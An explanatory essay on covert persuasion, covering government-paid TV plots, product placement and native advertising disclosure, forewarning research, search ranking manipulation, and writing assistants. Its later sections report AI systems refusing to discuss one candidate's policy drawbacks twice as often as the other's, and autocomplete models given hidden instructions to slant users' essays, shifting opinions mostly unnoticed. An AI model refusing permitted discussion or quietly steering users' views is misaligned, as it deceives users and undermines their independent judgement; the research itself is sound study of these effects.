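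Salon's *Propaganda for dollars* (2000) raised the question of whether the networks had broken payola laws, which require broadcasters to say on air when someone has paid for what they broadcast. The Federal Communications Commission later told the networks they should have named the office as a sponsor. Ira Glasser of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, called the government's attempt to alter programmes unconstitutional.

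Within weeks of the exposure, the office said it would award credit only after broadcast, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *White House issues new guidelines for reviewing TV scripts* (2000). This ended the negotiations over scripts, but the incentive remained and viewers were still not told about it. The acting director closed the scheme in a directive of 31 May 2001, according to Salon's *The quiet death of prime-time propaganda* (2001).

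The plots' effect on drug use is unknown. Robert Hornik and colleagues (2008) evaluated the wider advertising campaign using national surveys from 1999 to 2004 and found no sign that it had reduced marijuana use among young people. Some results suggested the opposite effect, as those who had seen more of the advertisements were later more likely to think that their peers used marijuana, perhaps because so many warnings made the drug seem common. Hidden messages may have had a different effect, but these surveys can't show whether they did.

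### The ethical objection to well-meant stories

William Brown and Arvind Singhal (1990) asked who decides which behaviour television should promote. Some of the episodes that earned credit from the drug office went well beyond health advice. In one, a teenager became a police informant after a minister told his parents that he should. In another, an employer tested all its workers for drugs. People who agree that drugs are dangerous can still disagree about using teenagers as informants or testing every worker. Viewers were watching for entertainment and had no reason to examine these plots as government policy.

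The objection also applies to Sabido's method, although its aims are often easier to defend. If a story works by keeping people from thinking of counterarguments, it can promote a bad cause in the same way as a good one.

Defenders reply that no popular story is neutral. Globo's novelas encouraged small families though nobody intended them to, and a writer who thinks about such effects may act more responsibly than one who ignores them. Sabido-style teams also base the values they promote on the country's laws and treaties. This limits how far they can impose their own preferences, but it gives little protection where the laws are unjust.

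This is a fair defence of writing stories with a purpose, but it doesn't justify hiding who pays for them. A credit naming a health ministry would let viewers judge the source without changing the plot. It might also weaken the story's effect, but if viewers are willing to be influenced when they don't know the sponsor, that is hardly evidence that they would accept the sponsor's influence.

A story's accuracy also matters. A drama that accurately shows how HIV spreads need not involve trickery in Noggle's sense, even if viewers never think about its purpose. An episode of *The Wayans Bros.* that earned drug-office credit showed marijuana causing a breakdown that ruined a career. Forbes compared the symptoms to those of angel dust, a far more dangerous drug. Anyone who believed this portrayal would have been misled about marijuana even if the episode had named its sponsor.

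### Fiction written by language models

A Sabido-style serial takes a team months to prepare and is the same for everyone who follows it, whereas an LLM can write a different story for each reader in seconds. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved producing fiction, including role-play and fan fiction. Heavy users accounted for much of this fiction, so the finding doesn't mean that a third of users ask for stories.

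Early evidence suggested that AI-written stories were slightly less absorbing than those of amateur writers. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 students and ChatGPT the same 100 prompts, such as a story about a creative saleswoman, with a limit of 400 words. They then had 380 people read one story each and didn't mention AI to them. On a seven-point scale of transportation, or absorption in a story, the students' stories averaged 4.90 and ChatGPT's 4.65, a gap of 0.21 SD. Readers enjoyed both equally.

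The gap may be largely due to pronouns. First-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and differences in personal pronoun use statistically accounted for much of the gap in transportation. Asking for a first-person narrator might be enough to narrow it. The stories also came from GPT-3.5 in September 2023, and companies have long since released better models.

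Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University reported the opposite result in August 2026. Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026) describes how 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and rated ChatGPT's as more absorbing and of higher quality. In two further experiments, 905 adults each read one human and one AI story on the same theme. About 40% identified the author correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other, no better than guessing. With only three stories of each kind, the result could depend heavily on which stories the researchers picked.

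Further training on a single author's books seems to improve a model's writing considerably. *Readers Prefer Outputs* (2025) found that readers preferred the writing of models trained this way to that of expert human writers. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers explains that when the models had only instructions and a few examples, readers with degrees in creative writing usually preferred the human text, while ordinary readers often rated the AI's higher. Training a model on one author cost about $81, compared with roughly $25,000 to hire a professional for the same amount of writing.

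None of these experiments measured whether a story changed its readers' attitudes. Researchers have published very little on that question, and far more on chatbots that persuade with arguments dense in factual claims. The closest evidence comes from a slightly older paper, *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024), which compared stories that people had written for social science research and campaigns with versions by ChatGPT running on GPT-4. In three preregistered experiments, ChatGPT's versions were often as persuasive as the originals. They were less absorbing in one experiment and about equally absorbing in the other two.

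Readers also raised fewer objections to ChatGPT's versions in two of the three experiments. This is hard to explain with Slater and Rouner's theory that people stop counterarguing because the story absorbs them, since ChatGPT's stories were no more absorbing. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent, logical prose made its stories seem true to life. A story that leaves little unexplained may give readers less to question, whether or not it absorbs them.

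A story can have less effect on readers who believe AI wrote it. In Chu and Liu's experiments, readers who saw an AI label were less absorbed in the story and accepted its message less. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of such labels on enjoyment among 254 readers of very short stories, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Before any exclusions, 14% of participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. Even readers who notice the label would not learn from it that someone had asked for a story favouring a particular medicine or political party.

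Personalised stories raise a further difficulty because readers may help to write them. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote their own stories about the risks of a policy with suggestions from an AI system, some of which could introduce events they had not planned. The paper reports that personalised stories made distant policy risks feel closer, though this could happen without changing someone's view of the policy. A person who accepts such a suggestion may later remember the event as their own idea, and a sponsor's name in the credits would do little to help them distinguish the AI's ideas from their own.

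## What happens when audiences see the intent: research from the 1960s to sponsored content

Elmer Davis wanted propaganda inside entertainment films because audiences wouldn't recognise it there. He assumed, as many persuaders have, that people resist a message once they see its purpose. Psychologists began testing that assumption in the early 1960s. They found that resistance depends heavily on whether people care about the subject and have a chance to think about it.

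### Reactance and forewarning

Jack Brehm offered one explanation in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). People believe they are free to think and act in certain ways, and when someone threatens one of those freedoms, they feel an unpleasant urge to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what that person wants. Stangor's *ELM and Resisting Persuasion* describes a girl whose parents warn her off smoking so forcefully that she becomes more likely to start. If Brehm is right, a speaker who announces "I'm going to change your mind" should meet resistance whatever the subject, because the announcement threatens the listener's freedom to keep an opinion.

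Announcements of this kind are forewarnings, which tell people that a persuasion attempt is coming or which side it will take. Allyn and Festinger (1961), in *The effectiveness of unanticipated persuasive communications*, had high school students listen to a talk arguing for a tough policy towards young drivers. They told one group the speaker's view beforehand and asked the other to judge his personality. The forewarned students changed their opinions less. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, estimated this difference at 0.51 standard deviations overall, 0.90 among students who felt the issue concerned them and 0.23 among the rest.

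William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1962) thought a warning would help people mainly by prompting them to prepare. They gave some people arguments defending health beliefs that almost nobody questions, then attacked those beliefs. A warning made these defences more effective. Without the defences, in the comparison Wood and Quinn use, a warning made practically no difference (0.02 SD). Someone who has never heard a belief questioned may have no reply ready, and a warning alone doesn't provide one.

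Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1977) studied what people think about between the warning and the message. They told some students that an expert would argue for an unwelcome policy, such as making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The students wrote down their thoughts in the few minutes before the talk, and those who had been warned were already writing objections. After the talk, the warned students were more opposed to the policy than students who had heard neither the warning nor the talk, by about 0.75 SD in each of two experiments.

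In the second experiment, Petty and Cacioppo also asked some students to write about the topic without warning them of the talk. These students resisted about as strongly as those who were warned, which suggests that the warning worked by getting people to think about the issue.

Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, compared two kinds of warning. Telling people that a speaker intended to persuade them reduced persuasion whether the warning came ten minutes before the talk or immediately before it. Telling them the speaker's topic and position reduced persuasion only when the warning came ten minutes before. Reactance could explain the difference, because people can reject a speaker's intentions at once but need time to think of counterarguments.

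Wood and Quinn's pooled results give less support to reactance. Warnings of intent alone reduced persuasion by 0.45 SD, about as much as warnings of topic and position (0.42 SD), although reactance theory implies that an announced intent to persuade should threaten freedom more. But few of the experiments measured whether participants felt threatened. One that did, by Fukada (1986), found that people who knew of the speaker's intent were more concerned about having their opinions manipulated. Wood and Quinn concluded that researchers still needed to test reactance directly.

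### When a warning moves people towards the message

Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses, one of experiments that measured attitudes after the message and one of experiments that measured them after the warning but before the message. In the table, a minus sign means the warning moved people away from the speaker's position.

| Situation | Number of studies | Average effect of the warning, in SD |
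|---|---|---|
| **After the message**, compared with people who heard it unwarned | 17 | −0.38 |
| The subject affected listeners personally | 6 | −0.92 |
| The subject affected them little | 6 | −0.01 |
| Another task distracted them after the warning | 3 | 0.20 (could be chance) |
| **Before the message**, compared with unwarned people | 20 | 0.37 |
| They expected an expert | 12 | 0.71 |
| They expected someone like themselves | 3 | −0.04 |
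| The researchers then cancelled the message | 7 | 0.08 (could be chance) |

On a 100-point scale with an SD of 20, the average reduction after the message would be about 7.6 points. But forewarned people were still persuaded a little. In seven experiments, people who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 SD closer to the speaker's position than people who received neither. This estimate is uncertain because the experiments' results differed. When Wood and Quinn allowed for those differences, the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.61.

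The results for distraction and personal involvement support Petty and Cacioppo's explanation. The warning no longer protected listeners who had to solve puzzles or do some other task after it. It also had no effect, on average, on people with little at stake, who had less reason to use the time to think of objections.

Warnings usually moved people towards the speaker's position before the message arrived. McGuire and Susan Millman had suggested in 1965 that people do this to protect their self-esteem. People who expect to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by moving towards the speaker's position in advance, and can then believe that the speaker didn't change their minds. This would explain why the shift was large when people expected an expert and absent when they expected a peer. The shift was also larger when the researchers said that the message had persuaded earlier audiences.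 When the subject affected people personally, they moved away from the speaker's position instead.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people move to the middle of the scale to look open-minded in a coming discussion. Wood and Quinn found little support for this as a general explanation. People who knew the topic but not the speaker's side hardly moved, although they could have moved to the middle just as easily. But in two experiments, people who expected to discuss an unimportant topic with an opponent did shift a long way, so Cialdini's explanation may be right for that situation.

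The evidence for the self-esteem explanation is indirect. Experiments that promised a message from an expert also tended to describe it as highly persuasive and to choose factual subjects, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the shift. The shift was also short-lived. It largely disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message, and in McGuire and Millman's own experiment the warning had no effect on attitudes once people had read the message.

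These experiments probably make warnings look more effective than they would be in everyday advertising. The researchers gave the warning within 15 minutes of the message and made sure people received it. They also chose messages that opposed what the audience already thought, whereas few people already dislike a brand of tomato sauce. Nearly all the experiments measured attitudes straight away, so they can't show whether resistance outlasts people's memory of the warning, which is the problem the sleeper effect raises.

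### Persuasion knowledge and busy shoppers

In everyday life, people often have to work out for themselves that someone is trying to persuade them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) tried to explain how. They argued that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. In their model, a person facing a sales pitch uses this persuasion knowledge along with what they know about the product and the seller. People build up persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, from advertisements, conversations and their own attempts to persuade others.

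Words can take on a different meaning once someone recognises them as a tactic. A customer trying on a coat may enjoy hearing the shop assistant use her first name until she learns that the company trains its staff to do so. The friendliness then seems like part of the job, and she may think less of the assistant, though not necessarily of the coat.

Friestad and Wright use "cope" rather than "resist" because people have goals of their own. A customer who wants a coat can ignore the shop assistant's flattery and use the information about the lining. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) describe how the idea spread from consumer psychology to advertising and many other fields. Much of this research treats recognising a persuasion attempt as the start of scepticism, a narrower claim than the original model makes.

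People can also fail to use the persuasion knowledge they have. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied reactions to a salesperson who flatters a customer. They proposed that people use this knowledge only if they infer an ulterior motive, which depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. When the motive was obvious, as when the compliment came just before a purchase, both the busy customer and an onlooker with nothing else to do became suspicious. When it was less obvious, the customer was more likely than the onlooker to think the salesperson sincere.

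The likely reason is that people first take a compliment at face value and need further thought to correct that impression. A customer who is checking the fit, the price and the time has less attention left for the correction. Someone checking whether a meal plan's seven dinners suit a family is in much the same position when the plan names a brand of sauce. The target of a message may therefore be less able to see its purpose than an onlooker.

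Attention may not be the only influence. *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* proposes that focusing on avoiding a bad outcome, rather than on gaining a good one, makes people use their persuasion knowledge more readily, even when they think equally hard. A shopper worried about wasting money might question a compliment that a shopper thinking about a party would enjoy.

### Payola, product placement and naming the sponsor

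American broadcasters' legal duty to name sponsors on air, which came up in the drug-office affair, dates from the Communications Act of 1934. In the 1950s, however, record companies were paying disc jockeys to play their songs, often without the station's knowledge. Listeners assumed the records reflected the disc jockey's taste or what was popular. The practice, known as payola, led to congressional hearings in 1959 and 1960.

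Congress responded in 1960 by extending the duty to disclose beyond the station. A record company that pays a disc jockey to play a record and the disc jockey who takes the money must both tell the station, which must then tell the audience. The law allows paying for airplay as long as the station tells listeners.

Product placement, in which a branded product appears in a film or programme under a commercial arrangement, fits these rules less neatly. In *E.T.* (1982), a boy lures an alien with Reese's Pieces. Their maker, Hershey, didn't pay for the scene but agreed to spend $1 million on a joint promotion. Sales rose sharply, though nobody can separate the effect of the scene from that of the promotion.

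The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) rules leave several gaps for such arrangements:

- A broadcaster generally doesn't have to disclose a product that it received free or very cheaply for use in a programme, unless the programme features the brand more than that use reasonably requires.
- A single announcement is usually enough. It can appear in the closing credits, after the story has had its effect and many viewers have stopped watching.
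- The FCC has waived the requirement for films made for the cinema and later shown on television, so a scene with a paid brand in it can reach viewers at home without a notice.

The rules also assume that naming the sponsor is enough for people to judge what they have seen. But someone who reads "promotional consideration provided by" and a company's name may not understand that the company influenced a scene.

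### Native advertising and the 2015 guidance

Online publishers faced a similar problem when they began selling native advertising, which takes the form of the articles, videos or posts around it. In 2014, for example, Netflix paid for a piece on the *New York Times* website about women in prison, to promote its prison drama *Orange Is the New Black*. The piece had interviews, statistics and a label identifying it as a paid post. A reader could learn a good deal about prisons from this advertisement.

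The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, published a policy statement and a guide for businesses in December 2015. The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature in a way that is likely to affect their choices. It judges the overall impression, so a true statement in small print doesn't make up for a misleading format. An advertisement doesn't need a label if its commercial purpose is obvious.

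The guide also recommends plain labels such as "Ad" or "Advertisement" and warns that "Promoted" or "Presented by" may leave readers unsure whether a company wrote the article or only helped fund it. It advises advertisers to put the label close to the headline, where people will look before they click, because a notice at the end of the article comes too late to help them decide whether to open it.

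In March 2016 the FTC announced a settlement with the retailer Lord & Taylor over the launch of a paisley dress. The company had paid an online fashion magazine to feature the dress, and had given the dress to 50 fashion influencers and paid them to post photographs of themselves wearing it. According to the FTC, the company reviewed the article and the posts in advance but didn't require anyone to disclose the payments. The dress sold out, which shows why a seller might want such an arrangement, but not how many buyers would have changed their minds if they had known about the payments.

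### How few readers recognise a labelled advertisement

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) tested the kind of labels that the FTC's guide discusses. They gave people a news-style article supposedly sponsored by a company, and varied the label's wording and its position at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Although every version carried a label, fewer than one in ten readers recognised the article as advertising.

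Labels with the words "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones such as "brand voice". Readers were also more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than at the top. When the researchers tracked eye movements in a second experiment, people looked at the middle label most often. Readers may skip the top of a web page because they expect banners and menus there. This complicates the FTC's advice, since a label by the headline comes at the right time but readers may not see it.

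Readers who recognised the article as an advertisement generally thought less of it and its sponsor. But the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, so the evidence that labels affect recognition is stronger than the evidence that recognition affects opinion.

Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens (2012) showed 116 people a television programme containing product placement, with no notice, a three-second notice or a six-second notice disclosing it. The longer notice in particular helped viewers recognise the placement as advertising. Viewers who recognised it tended to be more critical of the content, and those who were more critical tended to view the brand less favourably. But both notices also made people more likely to remember the brand, so a warning can still benefit the sponsor by drawing attention to it.

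In a later experiment, Boerman and her colleagues varied when the notice appeared. A notice before or during the sponsored content made viewers watch more critically and view the brand less favourably, but a notice afterwards did not. Viewers who already know about the sponsor can question a scene as they watch it, while those who find out later have to remember the scene and revise what they thought.

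Eisend, van Reijmersdal, Boerman and Tarrahi pooled experiments on sponsored content in a 2020 meta-analysis. On average, disclosures increased recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance, lowered people's opinions of the brand and the source, and made the content seem less credible. Results varied with the wording and timing of the disclosure and with whether people were aware of it. These averages are good evidence that disclosures can work, but weaker evidence of how often they work outside an experiment, where nobody has asked people to read the page.

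### From a notice to resistance

A notice protects people only if they see it, understand that it reveals an attempt to influence them, and then resist. Most of Wojdynski and Evans's readers either didn't see the notice or didn't understand it. In Wood and Quinn's experiments people usually received and understood the warning, but those who cared little about the subject didn't resist.

A simple formula shows how losses at each step add up:

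**E = E₀ × (1 − n × r)**

Here E₀ is the message's average effect with no notice, n is the share of people who recognise the intent, and r is the fraction of the effect that those people resist. People who don't recognise the intent experience the full effect, E₀, and those who do experience E₀ × (1 − r). E is the average effect over both groups.

The invented meal plan raised the sauce's rating by 4 points. If people who recognise the promotion resist half its effect, then r = 0.5.

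| Share who recognise the intent (n) | Calculation | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) | 3.8 points |
| 0.9 | 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) | 2.2 points |

These figures are hypothetical. If 10% of people recognise the intent, the notice removes only 5% of the effect, and if 90% do, it removes 45%, which still leaves more than half. A trial with 500 people in each group could easily miss either change, since its margin of error is about 2.5 points.

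Recognition combines the first two steps. If half of the users see a line saying the recipes are "in partnership with" a sauce company, and a fifth of those understand that the company paid to influence the recipes, then n is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Making the line visible enough for all users to see it would raise n to 0.2. Rewording it so that everyone who sees it understands it would instead raise n to 0.5.

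Some experiments in Wood and Quinn's tables allow a rough estimate of r because they compared forewarned people with both unwarned listeners and people who heard nothing. In Fukada's experiment, the forewarned group ended 0.85 SD closer to the message than people who heard nothing and 0.54 SD further from it than unwarned listeners. The message therefore moved unwarned listeners about 1.4 SD, and the warning removed nearly 40% of that effect. The same calculation gives about 70% for an experiment by Romero and colleagues (1996). In Hollander's 1974 experiment on joining the Peace Corps, the warning seems to have increased persuasion, which would make r negative. The samples were small, so 0.5 is a plausible value for r but far from established.

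Some people would recognise the promotion without a notice, and E₀ already includes their resistance, so n should count only the additional people whom the notice alerts. The formula also assumes that the message would have affected those people as much as everyone else. If most people who read labels would have ignored the brand anyway, the notice achieves less than the formula implies.

### Why recognition can leave persuasion intact

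People sometimes recognise an advertisement and want what it offers. Someone with a burst pipe may click on a plumber's search result marked "Ad" because a firm paying for customers is likely to be available. The label correctly indicates that the firm wants business, and the reader wants to hire a plumber.

Persuasion knowledge can increase trust. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which people who used it found a message more credible, contrary to the usual assumption that it makes people sceptical. This is most likely when people see the tactic as a good sign. A shopper who thinks about why a company offers a money-back guarantee may conclude that the product is probably good, because the company would lose money on refunds if it were poor.

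Recognizing persuasive intent may also change what people think of the messenger without changing what they think of the message. Textbooks often say that people discount celebrities paid to praise a product, and Lumen Learning also says this about paid expert witnesses. But a reader who distrusts an expert's motives can still check the expert's figures and find them correct. Likewise, soldiers who realized that *The Battle of Britain* was meant to raise morale had no obvious reason to reject its facts about British airfields.

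A low r therefore has two possible explanations. Readers may have considered the sponsor's interest and decided the information was still useful, or they may have seen the label and been too busy to think about it. The ratings would look the same in both cases, but researchers could distinguish them by varying the quality of the argument as well as the label. Readers who use their judgement should reject a weak sponsored argument more often than a strong one, while readers who merely react to the label should mark both down equally.

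The second reaction has a drawback when the content is accurate. A reader who dismisses everything in the Netflix article because a streaming company paid for it is less open to the company's influence but also learns less about women's prisons.

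## Search engines and writing assistants that favour one side, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, researchers have tested whether search engines and writing assistants can move users towards one side, even though users type the query, choose which results to open and decide which suggested words to keep. People use these tools for their own purposes, such as finding out about a candidate or finishing a letter. A sponsored article, by contrast, is the same for everyone who opens it, and readers can judge it as someone else's work.

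### Biased search rankings

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) included the paper in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego. Participants had to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, about whom they knew little. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. One group's list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard, another's began with those most favourable to Abbott, and a control group's list favoured neither.

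In some experiments the researchers disguised the bias by moving a page that favoured the other candidate near the top. They also ran a larger version online across the United States, and another in India during the 2014 general election, with undecided voters who knew the candidates well.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Users of biased lists who showed no awareness |
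|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, opposing page in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| US online, opposing page in third place | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

To measure awareness, the researchers asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, and counted them as aware only if they said yes and then described a bias. This indirect question avoided suggesting that the rankings were biased, but anyone who noticed the bias and didn't mind it counted as unaware. In the US online experiment, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among people who described the bias and by 36.3% among the rest. Only 120 people described it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

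The computer scientist Katharina Zweig points out in *Watching the watchers* that the vote figures are easy to misread. In the first San Diego experiment, each candidate had a group whose list favoured them. Gillard's votes rose from 8 to 22 in her group, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in his. Epstein and Robertson added the groups together and reported a rise from 31 to 46, or 48.4%. Nearly all of that rise was Gillard's, and a real manipulator would favour only one candidate. Zweig calculates that in India the favoured candidates gained 2% to 4% of all the voters in their groups.

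Epstein has often quoted higher figures of 20% or more overall and up to 80% in some groups. The Indian result reaches 19.8% only if one leaves out the 56 people who turned away from the favoured candidate. The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the US online sample. Zweig objects that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a few extreme results by chance.

Comparing the groups after the search avoids the problem of adding them together. In the US online experiment, Gillard ended with 70% of the vote when the search results favoured her, 54% when they favoured neither candidate and 33% when they favoured Abbott. The order of the results moved the vote by 16 to 21 percentage points, which is a large effect. But these voters knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no stake in the election. Epstein and Robertson worried that the Australian election was too abstract,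 and the effect was much smaller in India, where voters already had opinions and rival campaigns were competing for their votes.

The search engine was also artificial, and people used it once, for one task. The experiments can't show that any real search engine favours a candidate. Communications of the ACM quoted Google as saying that it made no ranking changes specific to elections or candidates. A ranking formula could still favour one side even if no one at the company intended it.

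### What alerts did

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested warnings on 3,600 people in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Without a warning, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner saying which candidate the rankings favoured cut the rise to 22.1%. When the researchers also marked each result with the candidate it favoured, the rise fell to 13.8%.

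The value of n × r in the previous section's formula was therefore about 0.43 for the banner and 0.65 for the detailed alert, far higher than most advertising labels are likely to achieve. The alerts were hard to miss and stated the direction of the bias. They also appeared while people could still act on them, and users responded by opening more of the lower-ranked pages. A real alert would be harder to build because someone would have to decide which pages favoured whom, whereas here four raters had done so in advance.

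Only a list that alternated between the candidates removed the effect completely. The researchers compared this to an equal-time rule, under which broadcasters give rival candidates the same airtime.

Many search engines now answer a question directly, which gives people less reason to look through the list of results. In the first experiment of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), votes for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1% with biased rankings alone and by 48.7% when an answer box was added. That difference could be due to chance, but people who saw the box opened fewer pages, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25.

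### A writing assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested a tool that suggests words as people write. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that offered the next words in grey whenever they paused. Writers could accept the words one at a time, ask for a new suggestion or keep typing.

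For half of the assisted writers, a hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. In early trials the model tended to go along with writers who argued firmly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Writers using the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. On average, each assistant shifted the opinion expressed in the essays by about 0.5 standard deviations.

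The writers' own opinions moved less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a difference of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved opinions 0.19 SD the other way. The control group had no assistant rather than a balanced one, but merely having an assistant can't explain the result, because the two assistants differed only in the side they took and moved opinions in opposite directions.

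Few people noticed the slant. Among writers who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% of the writers who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand. The assistants had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some writers may have come to believe they had held their new opinion all along.

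The experiment used a strongly biased assistant on a subject about which few people have fixed views, and participants took the survey soon after writing. It therefore shows that an assistant can change opinions, but not how much a mildly slanted one would change them over months of email.

### Why the writers' opinions changed

Haste may explain some of the slant, since paid participants could accept suggestions to finish sooner, and those who wrote fastest produced the most slanted essays. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Essays by people who spent four to six minutes on the task still had a clear slant, at 0.34 SD. Haste would also explain participants' survey answers less easily than their essays.

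The assistant may also have given people arguments they hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the slant appeared in the first sentence instead of growing as the arguments accumulated. This evidence isn't decisive, since the first suggestion may contain the best argument.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues provides a better test. It appeared as a 2024 preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, and *Science Advances* published it on 11 March 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the study included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. As Science News Explores' *Sneaky* explains, they wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools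 should use standardised tests or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants did not notice the bias.

According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. If people were only learning new arguments, reading them should have worked about as well. The researchers think people persuade themselves by writing the biased views. This explanation draws on self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have said and done. Someone who has just written three sentences defending standardised tests may conclude that they support the tests.

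Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* reports that people who used none of the suggested text also moved towards the assistant's position. Accepting the assistant's words therefore can't fully explain the shift, though reading the suggestions may still have influenced what people wrote themselves. The people who rejected every suggestion also chose to do so rather than being assigned to, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affect the comparison.

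Writers may also have treated the assistant's view as the normal or expert one. Most of Jakesch's participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it wasn't. In their comments, though, participants gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. The researchers didn't vary how expert or human the assistant seemed, so they could not test this explanation directly.

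### Why warnings failed for writers

Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant might be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither message significantly reduced the change in participants' opinions.

The search alerts may have worked better because they were more specific, naming the favoured candidate and marking each page, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues modelled their messages on the general cautions in real AI products. Someone who distrusts a search result can also open another, whereas a writer has already read a suggestion before rejecting it. A writer trying to finish a sentence also has little attention to spare for the assistant's slant, much like Campbell and Kirmani's busy shopper.

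Warning people that a chatbot favours one political side can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The warning was a mixed success, because it led people to resist claims that most economists accept.

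### Political lean that nobody ordered

Researchers chose which side to favour in the experiments on rankings and writing assistants, but a chatbot can also favour one side because of its training. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked each of 18 LLMs 100 times to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and 16 picked Biden every time. The models also refused to discuss the drawbacks of Biden's policies about twice as often as those of Trump's (35.6% compared with 16.9%).

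Some of this lean appeared after the models' initial training on text. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, chose Biden 47 times out of 100 before its developers trained it to follow instructions, and every time afterwards. The researchers couldn't say which part of that training was responsible. Learning from users' approval can push a model in directions its developers did not choose, but these results don't show that this happened here.

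Potter's team then had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, over five exchanges. The team did not instruct the models to persuade. Before and after the discussion, people divided 100 points between the candidates. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in the share of people favouring each candidate widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Those who talked to a model moved between 1.5 and 2.3 points further towards Biden, depending on the model, than 240 people who only wrote down their own thoughts.

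The wider lead attracts more attention because it sounds like an election result, but only the smaller figures account for the effect of thinking about politics during the task. Even these don't establish that the chatbots' lean caused the change, because no group talked to a balanced chatbot and other aspects of the conversation might have had an effect. Among undecided voters, though, more pro-Biden answers were associated with larger shifts. But among Trump supporters, Llama 3, the model that favoured Biden most openly, had the smallest effect, and some of these supporters complained about its bias.

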